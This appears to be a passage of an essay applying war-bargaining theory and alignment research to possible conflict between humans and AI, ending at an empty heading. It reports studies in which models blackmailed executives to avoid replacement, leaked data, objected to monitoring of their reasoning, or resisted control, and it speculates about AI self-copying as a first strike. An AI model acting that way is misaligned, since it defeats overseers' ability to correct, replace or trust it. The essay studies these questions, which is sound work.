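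In *Man, the State and War*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1959) argued against theories that blame war mainly on human nature. In a line that Pechlivanis quotes, Waltz says that if human nature caused the war of 1914, it also caused the peace of 1910. If people are self-interested by nature, they were self-interested in both years, so self-interest alone can't explain why the great powers of Europe went from peace to war.

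Waltz put more weight on anarchy, the lack of any authority above states that could stop them fighting. Pechlivanis replies that anarchy was also the same in both years. He compares Waltz's explanation to saying that a sick man died because he took no medicine. In a later book, Waltz turned his own argument around, arguing that the people and states involved vary too much to explain why war keeps happening (Rolf 2025, *What's wrong with these pictures?*).

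Self-interest may be necessary for human wars even though it is also present in peacetime, just as oxygen is necessary for a house fire but is also present in houses that don't burn. However, group loyalty can also lead people to fight when they personally stand to lose. To predict fighting between humans and AI, we would need to know not only that both sides pursue their own interests, but also what makes some clashes of interest harder to settle than others.

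### A split that both sides prefer

The political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why two rational sides would fight. War destroys lives and resources, so both sides would do better to agree in advance on the outcome the war would have produced. He leaves aside wars that start because leaders are irrational, or because the leaders who order them don't suffer the losses.

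Suppose an AI and a human government both want a group of data centres worth 100 to each of them. They agree that the AI would have a 60% chance of winning a fight and taking everything, and that fighting would do 10 worth of damage to each side. The AI can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and the government 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives the AI between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than fighting.

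In general, if the whole prize counts as 1, the AI's share *x* has to satisfy

*p* − *c*ᴬ < *x* < *p* + *c*ᴴ

where *p* is the AI's chance of winning and the two *c* terms are the costs of war to the AI and to the humans. The range is as wide as the two costs added together, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. What matters is how large the costs are relative to the prize. If the data centres were worth only 20 to each side and fighting still cost 10, the AI would expect just 2 from a war and the humans would expect to lose by it.

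The AI's motives don't appear in the formula. An AI that wanted the data centres in order to design malaria drugs would face the same choice as one that wanted them for itself. Its attitude to risk does matter, because Fearon assumes that neither side likes to gamble. Suppose the AI's project can't work with fewer than 80 of the 100 data centres. The humans won't offer more than 70, so the AI does better to fight for a 60% chance of success. If the project needs only 20, any share between 20 and 70 suits both sides. It is therefore easier to reach a deal with an AI that needs little, even if it cares only about its project.

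Fearon also assumes that the two sides can divide the prize. They often can, even when the prize looks indivisible. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts among families, and countries have sold each other territory. An off switch seems harder to divide, since it either works or doesn't. But operators could offer the AI system something else in return for a working switch, such as notice before they use it or a promise to store the system instead of deleting it.

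### How the deal can disappear

Now suppose the two sides disagree about the AI's chance of winning. The AI estimates 0.8, so it expects 80 − 10 = 70 from fighting and won't accept less. The humans estimate 0.5, so they expect 50 − 10 = 40 for themselves and will let the AI have at most 60. No split satisfies both, because the gap between the estimates, worth 30, is larger than the 20 that the two sides would together lose by fighting.

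The two sides could try to compare evidence. Fearon argues that two fully rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement means at least one knows something the other doesn't. But each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, so its statements are hard to believe. A side may also lose an advantage by proving it has one. If an AI has found a security flaw that would let it win, showing the flaw to the humans would let them fix it.

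A side may also fight to protect its reputation. Fearon suggests that small groups sometimes fight losing wars against large states to seem hard to subdue. Similarly, a developer might refuse to make a small concession to one AI system because later systems could learn that threats work.

Even when both sides agree about the odds, they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Suppose the AI wins 75% of the time if it attacks first and 45% if the humans do. The AI then needs at least 65 to leave the humans alone, but they will give it no more than 55, because they could expect 45 by attacking first. This closely resembles Hobbes's argument about fear, but it doesn't require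 either side to be uncertain about the other's motives.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks a first-strike advantage mostly makes other disputes more dangerous by narrowing the range of possible deals. The advantage could be unusually large between an AI and its operators, because operators who act first may only need to cut the power, while an AI that acts first may be able to copy itself elsewhere.

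A change in power can have the same effect. In the original example, both sides put the AI's chance of winning at 0.6. If everyone knows this will rise to 0.9 before they settle on a split, the AI could by then expect 80 from fighting, so the humans would get at most 20. If the humans fight today, they can expect 30. The AI would willingly promise today to take only 60 later, but once it was stronger it would have reason to ask for more, and nobody could make it keep its word. The humans therefore attack now, even though the two sides agree on the facts and a 60–40 split would be better for both.

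Fearon also works out a version in which the two sides divide an income again every year and the stronger side can offer concessions in the meantime. Suppose the AI makes the offers. Its chance of winning is *p*₁ this year and *p*₂ from next year on, a unit of income next year is worth *δ* of a unit this year, and war would cost the humans *c* years' income. The humans should attack in the first year if

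*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)²

If *δ* is 0.9, all future income is worth ten years' income today. If war costs the humans one year's income, a tenth of the total, and the AI's present chance of winning is 0.6, they should attack whenever they expect that chance to rise above about 0.68. This holds even if the AI offers them the entire first year's income. Fairly small shifts in power can therefore be dangerous if they are permanent.

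In this kind of war, the weakening side fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. Fearon gives the example of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, which threatened to give Iraq more power over oil prices but did not lead the United States to expect to be invaded itself. He adds that a rising power may gain by giving up some of its new strength. An AI in that position might accept limits on its growth if people could check that it was keeping to them.

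### Why AI may be a harder case

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can predict what others will do and plan accordingly, and have roughly human-level power. A single very capable agent, or many copies of one system, could fight a war without having a government. The result might look more like a civil war than a war between countries.

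Goldstein thinks humans and AI would disagree more about their odds of winning a war than humans do with each other. Nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war. There have been no earlier wars between humans and AI to learn from, and weapons designed for people, such as nerve gas, may be useless against software. AI systems also tend to behave less predictably in unfamiliar situations, such as a war.

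All of this makes the outcome hard to predict, but the two sides could be equally unsure and still agree on their chances of winning. Goldstein recognises this and gives further reasons to expect disagreement. An AI may analyse evidence very differently from people. People may also be overconfident, because many doubt that AI systems will ever be real agents. Someone who regards an AI as a docile tool will feel certain of winning and see no reason to bargain.

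Unlike generals facing an enemy, developers can run an AI system thousands of times in simulated situations and see what it does. This could make human estimates better than Goldstein expects, unless the system behaves differently when it can tell that it is being tested.

His argument about shifting power is stronger. AI systems improve, sometimes suddenly, as developers use more data and computing power, and AI now does a growing share of the research that improves them. Countries rarely change so fast, but when one seems about to, its rivals sometimes attack, as Israel did in 1981 when it bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq. By the same logic, humans could be the ones who attack first in a conflict with AI.

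Some possible deals would themselves shift power. An AI would be weaker in every later dispute if it accepted an off switch, and stronger if people allowed it a limited amount of self-improvement. Either concession would change the terms of later bargaining, so neither side could treat it as a final settlement.

Goldstein also considers what would happen once a war had started. Each side can fight a limited war or try to destroy the other completely. He gives these payoffs, with the row player's first:

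| | Other side fights total war | Other side fights limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **Total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **Limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Limited war is best for both sides, but on these numbers, a side should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that its opponent will too. Human enemies often come to expect restraint from each other without talking, by relying on what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points. These are obvious places to stop, such as a coastline or the division between nuclear and conventional weapons.

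Many focal points depend on symmetry. An army may spare the enemy's cities partly because it has cities of its own that the enemy could attack. An AI may have no cities and no clear equivalent of civilians, and its data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein therefore worries that a war between humans and AI would be especially likely to escalate.

He proposes remedies for these problems. War games, better tests of AI capabilities and research into how AI systems work could all reduce disagreement about each side's odds of winning. Limits on the growth of AI capabilities, and on AI systems improving other AI systems, would slow the shift in power. He suggests creating focal points by clearly separating civilian from military AI, or by publishing a "price list" that matches each human city with a group of computers. He also suggests giving AI systems a territory, perhaps Antarctica.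 He would encourage trade and bring AI systems into democratic politics, since democracies almost never fight each other.

Tests and limits on growth look useful even if AI never becomes an independent power. Giving AI its own territory is more doubtful, because data centres that people had agreed not to touch would increase the AI's chance of winning a fight, which is the kind of shift Goldstein warns about. The evidence on democracies also may not apply to AI, because it comes from countries whose voters can lose their children in a war, and an AI citizen with a backup copy might find war much less frightening.

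### Attack, ignore or trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and Goldstein argue that current law makes a clash more dangerous. On their account, a company owns its AI system and can therefore delete or retrain it at any time. The company has good reason to do so if the system spends effort on goals of its own, and the system has good reason to prevent this. Since police and governments would support the company, the system also has reason to treat people in general as a threat.

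They represent the situation as a game in which each side can attack or ignore the other. For humans, an attack includes shutting the system down. The AI's payoff comes first:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The humans and the AI each get more by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if they left each other alone. Salib and Goldstein chose this game, a prisoner's dilemma, partly because it is the hardest such game to escape, and they accept that other games might fit the situation better.

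Giving AI systems a legal right not to be deleted could prevent fighting, but the peace would be fragile. Suppose that with this right, an AI that obeys gets 1,500 and the humans who exploit it get 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by attacking, which would bring it only 1,000, and the humans still prefer exploiting it to ignoring it. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the humans and an obedient AI would have only 3,999 to share. No division would work, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and the humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to ignoring it. Humans also have to give something up every day to respect the right, so the AI has a reason to doubt that they will respect it for long.

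Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which companies already have. A contract not to attack would be useless, because if one side broke it there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. Each side gets something it values more than what it gives up. The AI needs property rights to keep its earnings, and the right to sue so that nobody can destroy it to avoid paying.

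In the model, each trade is worth 3 to both sides. An attack still brings 5,000 but ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, so peaceful trade eventually yields more than attacking.

They leave out the possibility that later trades are worth less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally only increase the number of trades needed. This is true only if the decline is very slow. On their numbers, an endless series of trades is worth more than 5,000 only if the value falls by less than 0.06% from one trade to the next. That is about 20% a year with one trade a day, or about 3% a year with one trade a week. Larger trades would allow a faster decline, but an AI that expected to need people less each year might never find peace more profitable.

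Trade also doesn't remove the fear of attack. A side that expects the other to attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium. When peaceful trade is worth 6,000 in total to each side, each should trade only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. When trade is worth 10,000, a chance of about 17% is enough. Contract rights can therefore make peace much easier to reach, but each side must still think the other is likely enough to trade.

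### The case for trade or avoidance

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, expects trade to prevail over fighting. He argues that agents with different values often compromise because war is wasteful, and that AI systems could pursue their goals within a shared legal system, as people do. On this view, an entirely self-interested AI could still keep its contracts, just as a baker who cares only about money still has to sell good bread.

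There is evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have less conflict between the two groups today. In an experiment, researchers gave randomly chosen Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks, and those people became more likely to vote for peace. Because the participants were chosen at random, the result can't be explained by peaceful people being more interested in trading.

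But trade has not always protected people from those with power over them. In early modern Portugal, the Inquisition targeted wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and seized their assets. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones, which hurt the country's trade. The Inquisition went on anyway, because it kept what it took and others bore most of the loss. An AI, or a company that owned one, might also be able to take the gains from an attack and leave others with the losses.

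Animal behavior is another reason to doubt that clashing interests must end in violence. Small cleaner fish swim into the mouths of much larger predators to eat debris and parasites. A predator could swallow its cleaner, but it benefits more from repeated cleaning than from one small meal. Other species mostly avoid each other. In the 1950s, the ecologist Robert MacArthur studied five species of warbler that ate insects in the same North American conifers and found that they tended to feed in different parts of the trees.

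AI systems might similarly want different things than people do. They don't need farmland or drinking water, though their data centres use land, water and a great deal of electricity. How much they would compete with us depends on how much of these resources their goals require. The warblers can share a tree partly because none of them has any use for the whole tree, but an AI with open-ended goals could want more of all three resources.

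### When one side is much stronger

The cleaner fish is safe because it does something the predator can't do for itself. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans could still have something to offer once AI can do every job better, which many people doubt. They rely on the economic idea of comparative advantage, that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at every job. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 designs or check 100 reports, while a person can produce one design or check ten reports. For each report the AI checks, it makes one fewer design. If it instead gives the person half a design for each report they check, it keeps the other half, and the person gets five designs in an hour instead of one.

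This shows that trade would be worthwhile if both sides kept their resources, but not that the AI would rather trade than take the person's resources. If the land and electricity that support the person could run another copy of the AI, that copy could check 100 reports in the time the person takes to check ten. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that people will earn enough to meet their needs. Horses could still pull carts after trucks and tractors arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed, and their numbers fell sharply.

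Salib and Goldstein accept that a sufficiently powerful AI might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. They limit their argument to the wide range of systems that people can't simply switch off but that couldn't reliably overpower humanity. Goldstein sets the same limit on his own analysis. He says bargaining models don't apply to people who step on anthills, because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power grows.

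Hobbes's argument has a similar limit because it assumes that people are roughly equal. Even the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or with the help of others, so everyone has something to fear and some hope of winning. An AI far more powerful than humanity would have much less reason to attack out of fear, but also less reason to keep a promise.

Fearon's formula still applies in such a case. If an AI had a 99% chance of winning and its losses from fighting were worth only 1, it could expect a net 98 of the 100 from a war. Both sides would still prefer a deal, but the humans would get at most 2, so peace would not mean that they had kept much of what they cared about.

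## What models learn from human writing

Bargaining theory doesn't explain where each side's goals come from. An AI could acquire goals like ours from human writing, because language models learn by predicting what people write, and people often write about wanting to stay alive, keep their jobs and get their fair share. People have evolutionary reasons for wanting these things, but a model could learn the same goals without evolving them or working out that survival is useful.

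People also write stories about machines, and many of those machines fight back when someone tries to switch them off. A model could therefore learn self-interest from text about people, text about AI, or both. Developers could filter out most text about AI, but they couldn't filter out human self-interest without losing most human writing.

### From many characters to one

Marks and colleagues propose a persona selection model, in which a language model learns many characters in pretraining and post-training picks one of them, the Assistant. The language model learns these characters because predicting an angry letter or a forum argument requires some grasp of what the writer wants. Each post-training example is evidence about the Assistant's character, and makes the Assistant more like someone who would give the answer in that example.

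This explains an otherwise strange result called emergent misalignment. Researchers trained models to put security holes in code, and the models also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in other ways. The effect went away when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because a person who writes it on request is only following instructions.

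Descriptions of a character can also change a model's behaviour. In another experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so, but the model replied in German when told to answer as Pangolin. A model trained on claims that AIs resist shutdown might similarly resist it once the model learns that it is an AI.

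Assistants sometimes behave like the people or the fictional machines in their training text. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors". Another Claude model, which was managing vending machines, promised to deliver a customer's order in person, wearing a blue blazer and red tie. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal, which is a stock example in writing about AI takeover.

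Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) adds evidence from inside a model. Researchers recorded patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it wrote stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. They then strengthened some of these patterns in an early version of the model while it faced replacement and had a chance to blackmail an executive over an affair. Without this change, the model chose blackmail 22% of the time. Strengthening "desperate" raised the rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. Moderate "anger" also raised it, but at high levels the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage, much as a furious person might.

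These patterns came from pretraining, although post-training changed how they activate. The experiment shows that what a model has learned about emotions, largely from human text, can affect what the Assistant does as well as how it talks, but it doesn't show that the model feels anything.

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant's character explains everything an AI system does. For example, a model trained to keep users talking might learn to switch between characters until one holds the user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters wanted to.

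### Changing what models read about AI

If models copy what they read about AI, changing what they read should change how they behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. One model read ordinary web text. Another read web text from which the researchers had removed most discussion of AI, replacing about 9% of the pretraining documents. The other two read ordinary web text with about 1% artificial documents added. One model's artificial documents described AIs behaving badly, and the other's described AIs behaving well.

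The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, the model had to choose whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own goals. The bad answer was always one that could help an AI achieve any of many different goals, for instance by keeping it running or getting it more resources. The artificial documents covered the situations in about two thirds of the questions. The table shows how often each model chose the bad answer before post-training.

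| What the model read | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45% to 9% came partly from the model having seen the answers, since each covered question had about 2,800 documents on the same situation. The drop from 40% to 6% is better evidence that the model learned something more general. The filtered model's results suggest that existing writing about AI makes models behave worse, though that model still chose the bad answer fairly often. Some of those choices may come from reading about selfish people, but others may be mistakes, because a model that guessed at random would score 50%.

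Stories about evil machines did less damage than we might expect. The extra bad examples made no difference in situations they didn't cover. After all four models went through the same post-training, the one trained on the bad examples behaved better than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that including bad behaviour in early training may make it easier for later training to target. The benefit of the good examples lasted through post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on them chose the bad answer 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text.

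*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people to avoid shutdown in tests where the models could use tools. It concludes that safety training had mostly covered ordinary chat, so when the models acted as agents, they fell back on what pretraining had taught them about AIs, most likely through science fiction. One clue is that in a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

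They then trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail, but the best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This is stronger evidence than the multiple-choice results because the training text was very different from the test. The reduction doesn't show how much of the original 65% came from science fiction, since good examples could lower the rate whatever the cause.

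### Changing the character

Developers can also change the Assistant directly, and a small change can cause others. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 normally denies being conscious. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua and colleagues (2026) trained it on 600 examples to say that it is conscious and has feelings. It then sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, objected to people monitoring its reasoning, and said it wanted lasting memory and more independence, although none of these preferences appeared in the examples.

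Nearly all the conscious beings in human writing are people, who value survival and privacy, and the model may have drawn its new preferences from them. It may also have drawn on fictional AIs, since it still described itself as an AI, and a separate model that the researchers trained to claim to be a conscious human behaved somewhat differently. The change was not simply towards selfishness, because the model stayed helpful, acted on its new preferences only when the researchers invited it to, and expressed empathy for people more often. Two other models changed in the same directions, but less.

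Training can make models describe themselves in more human-like or more machine-like ways. In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) asked five small models questions such as "Do you fear death?" and rewarded human-like answers. They also trained a second version of each model with the reward reversed, which made it more machine-like. The human-like versions were less easily swayed by users' opinions but worse at answering questions truthfully. These results concern what models say, which may differ from what they do.

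In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to change what models do when they face replacement. They wrote documents that explained how fear of termination can undermine good judgment and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about ending. They trained two models on these documents and then on sample conversations. In the test, a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and could try to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company data. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Documents and conversations together worked much better than either alone.

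A simpler experiment suggests why explanations help. Li and colleagues trained two copies of a model on the same conversations about cheese, in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. One copy had first read that the assistant liked these cheeses because they were affordable, and the other that it liked them because they were American. The first copy then preferred affordable art and transport, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions. A set of examples is usually consistent with several characters, and what a model has read helps determine which one it adopts.

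Making the Assistant a good person might seem the safest choice. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, argue that it carries a risk of its own. They used a method in which a model criticises and rewrites draft answers to fit a written constitution, and other models then learn from the rewritten answers. They compared three constitutions:

- **Virtuous.** Based on Aristotle's ethics, it praised honesty, justice and temperance, but also called for autonomy, dignity and the pursuit of excellence.
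- **Subordinate.** Based on Aristotle's account of natural slaves, it called for obedience and acceptance of an assigned role.
- **Generic.** It asked for a helpful and harmless assistant.

The researchers first asked whether the models would endorse 779 statements on topics such as gaining power or avoiding oversight. They also ran 50 conversations in which a user with apparent authority pressed a model to give something up, such as computing power or the ability to act without approval. In another 240 scenarios, a model with tools read emails about a decision affecting it, such as its organisation's plan to replace it or limit its access to tools.

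In all of these tests, the Virtuous models resisted human control more than the Subordinate ones. In the conversations, the gap grew with more training. Further training on the Virtuous constitution also made a Generic model endorse more of the risky statements, while further Generic training had no significant effect. But the Subordinate models were easier to misuse: they were more willing to help with requests such as harassment, misinformation and weapons, presumably because a character that always obeys will also obey bad people.

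The paper's title overstates its results. In the email scenarios, a model counted as resisting whether it tried blackmail or only asked its organisation to reconsider. The Virtuous constitution also told models to value their autonomy, so the experiment can't show that honesty or kindness leads to resistance. Del Pinal and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of risk doesn't show what a powerful AI would do to people. Still, their results make it plausible that a developer who asks for a model that acts like a wise and good person will get one that expects a reason before being switched off. That would be self-interested but not necessarily selfish. We usually admire people who stand up for themselves without mistreating others.

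### What imitation passes on

Human writing includes many stories of parents who go hungry so that their children can eat and strangers who jump into rivers to save someone. A model that learns selfishness from human writing can learn generosity from it too, which is roughly why Heylighen expects language models to pick up human values along with human knowledge. Anyone who predicts that AI will be selfish because it imitates humans therefore has to explain why it would imitate their selfishness more than their generosity.

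One possible reason is that writing is not a representative sample of life. Murders and betrayals are far more common in novels than in most people's lives, and a character who is happy to hand their job to a successor gives a novelist little conflict to write about. Marks and colleagues note that characters who are comfortable with being turned off or modified are rare in fiction, and recommend adding such characters to the training text. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this can work.

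Imitation also makes some human motives more relevant to AI than their evolutionary origins would suggest. A machine without the brain circuitry for revenge could still act it out after training on enough revenge stories. Marks and colleagues worry that if a model portrays the Assistant as a being that people have mistreated, it might also portray the Assistant as resentful and have it sabotage its developer. They don't think training the Assistant to deny such feelings would necessarily help, because the model might infer that the Assistant is lying.

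Learning from human writing gives the analogy between humans and AI a causal basis that it otherwise lacks, but this supports only some predictions. Human psychology is probably a better guide to which traits go together than to which traits a particular AI will have. We can use it to infer that a character who sabotages code may be malicious in other ways, or that a desperate one may do something reckless. We can't use it to predict how much an assistant will mind being replaced, because developers can change that a great deal by training the assistant on text, whereas reading a few thousand pages wouldn't stop a person from fearing death.

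### When task training changes the character

Developers increasingly train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for results such as correct proofs or working code. This could make the models less like people. Neural networks have become superhuman at chess and Go through reinforcement learning without human games to copy, so whatever drives their play didn't come from human characters. Marks and colleagues accept that much more post-training might have a similar effect on language models. They report, from impression rather than measurement, that their account didn't seem to become less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

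*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) supports the objection with the finding in its title. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests more directly whether the effects of early training documents survive task training. Researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, and another copy on documents about badly behaved AI. They then trained both copies, and a third that had seen neither set of documents, on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

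The three copies still differed in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, but by less than in the original study. In most chat tests, it made little difference whether a copy had read about good AI or bad AI. The reading mattered least when the models acted as agents, in the tests that most resemble the work people want AI agents to do. The three copies' average scores on those tests did not differ significantly.

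Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a small amount of later training can override a motive that a model has learned from documents. Their models chose which ship to send on a trading run. The researchers trained one model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit.

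In conversation, the model could still recall the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning on a different model that reasoned before answering. This model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning but still chose the more profitable ship. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar gap. In that paper, a model came to believe from documents that exploiting loopholes to earn reward was compatible with good behaviour, and it defended this belief in debate. But when it learned to exploit loopholes, it still began to behave badly in other ways.

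In contrast, Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents and stories lasted through reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) also reports that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behaviour well beyond the areas covered in training, and that the improvement held up under pressure from adversarial users. The results most likely differ because of what the training rewarded. Kutasov and colleagues' reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, so it reinforced the character in the documents, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers and did little to preserve any particular character.

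If training on tasks weakens what models learn from human writing, the models won't necessarily become less self-interested. We would have less reason to expect an AI to take revenge, but also less reason to expect it to feel bound by a promise or hold back out of pity. An agent that cared only about finishing its task would still have a reason to avoid being switched off, as Omohundro argued, because it couldn't finish the task once it was off.

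## Sharing games played by people and by models

Economists have spent decades measuring how far fairness and pity restrain people's self-interest, mostly with small games played for real money. The results test the premise that people are selfish. Researchers now give the same games to language models, which lets them compare models with people.

### What pure self-interest predicts

In the dictator game, one player receives money, such as £10, and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) points out that someone who cared only about money would give nothing. The stranger loses out on every pound the dictator keeps, so keeping everything is selfish as well as self-interested.

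In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and if the responder rejects the split, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept even a penny, so a proposer who expects this should offer a penny. But even a completely selfish proposer may make a generous offer if low offers are likely to be rejected. Suppose responders accept £1 out of £10 only 30% of the time but accept £4 95% of the time. Offering £1 earns the proposer 0.3 × £9 = £2.70 on average, while offering £4 earns 0.95 × £6 = £5.70.

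In the public goods game, several players each decide how much of their own money to put into a common fund. The experimenters multiply the fund and share it equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, give each player's payoff as

payoff = (*e* − *c*) + *αC*/*N*

where *e* is what each player starts with, *c* is this player's contribution, *C* is everyone's contributions added together, *N* is the number of players, and *α* is the multiplier, which is more than 1 but less than *N*. With four players, 100 points each and a multiplier of 2, a player who puts in 100 points gets only 50 of them back. A self-interested player therefore contributes nothing. If everyone does this, each finishes with 100 points, although they would each have 200 if everyone contributed. A lone free-rider does best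 of all, with 250. The prisoner's dilemma presents two players with much the same problem.

### How people play

*Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled about 25 years of experiments and found that people give away about 28% of the money on average. About 36% of people give nothing, so the rest give about 44% on average. About one in six split the money evenly. In the ultimatum game, proposers offer about 40% on average, and responders reject about 16% of offers even though this costs them money. Fear of rejection may explain why proposers offer more than dictators give, but it can't explain why dictators give anything.

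*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites human averages for the other two games. People contribute about 38% of their money in public goods games and cooperate about 37% of the time in one-off prisoner's dilemmas.

Average offers differ a lot between societies. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small societies around 2000. The Machiguenga of Peru offered about 26% on average, while the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia offered about 58%. *Social preferences across different populations* describes field studies in which people with more exposure to markets made higher offers in the ultimatum and dictator games. The prediction that AI will be as selfish as humans therefore depends on which humans it is compared with.

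Giving also depends on how experimenters set up the game. Dictators give about half as much when nobody, including the experimenters, can tell who gave what. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an online record of attempts to reproduce the study, Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann rechecked Engel's analysis in 2014 and found it robust, with the important exception that people give less when they can also take money from the other player. One possible reason is that keeping everything is the meanest choice in the ordinary game but looks fairly decent compared with taking the other player's money.

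These results suggest that people care about meeting a standard as well as about the stranger. Niszczota and Antoniou use a simple formula for this, in which a player who gives less than the norm gets

*u* = *x* − *γ*(*c*\* − *c*)²

Here *x* is the money the player ends up with, *c* is the amount given, *c*\* is the amount the norm requires, and *γ* is how much the player minds breaking the norm. If the norm is to give £5 out of £10, the player's best choice is to give 5 − 1/(2*γ) pounds. A dictator with *γ* = 0.25 gives £3, close to the human average, and one with *γ* below 0.1 gives nothing. The formula can therefore describe both the people who give and the roughly one third who don't.

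### Whether giving is selfish underneath

Psychological egoism is the view that everyone's ultimate aim is always their own benefit. Someone who holds this view can accept all of these results and say that the dictator who gives away £3 does so to relieve guilt. The formula seems to support this reading, since it treats breaking the norm as a loss to the giver.

In 1726 the bishop and philosopher Joseph Butler gave a reply to egoism that is still good. He argued that people can get pleasure from helping someone only if they already want that person to do well, so the pleasure can't be what they wanted in the first place. Critics also object that egoism predicts nothing if every possible choice counts as selfish.

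Some versions of egoism do make predictions. If people help only to escape the distress of watching someone suffer, they should help less when they can leave. Daniel Batson and colleagues tested this in 1981 by showing students a woman who appeared to be receiving electric shocks and offering them the chance to take her place. Among students who believed she was unlike them, 64% volunteered if they would otherwise have to keep watching, compared with 18% if they could leave. Among those who believed she was like them, which Batson expected to increase empathy, 91% volunteered even though they could leave. The groups were small, and an egoist can still say that these students helped to avoid feeling guilty afterwards.

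For predicting conflict, it doesn't matter much whether the dictator is kind or afraid of feeling guilty, because the stranger gets the same £3. The premise that humans pursue their own interests is true of most people much of the time, and most dictators keep more than they give. But most also give something to a stranger who can't reward or punish them. If we predict AI from human behaviour, we should expect a mixture of selfishness and restraint that varies with the situation.

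### Models as dictators

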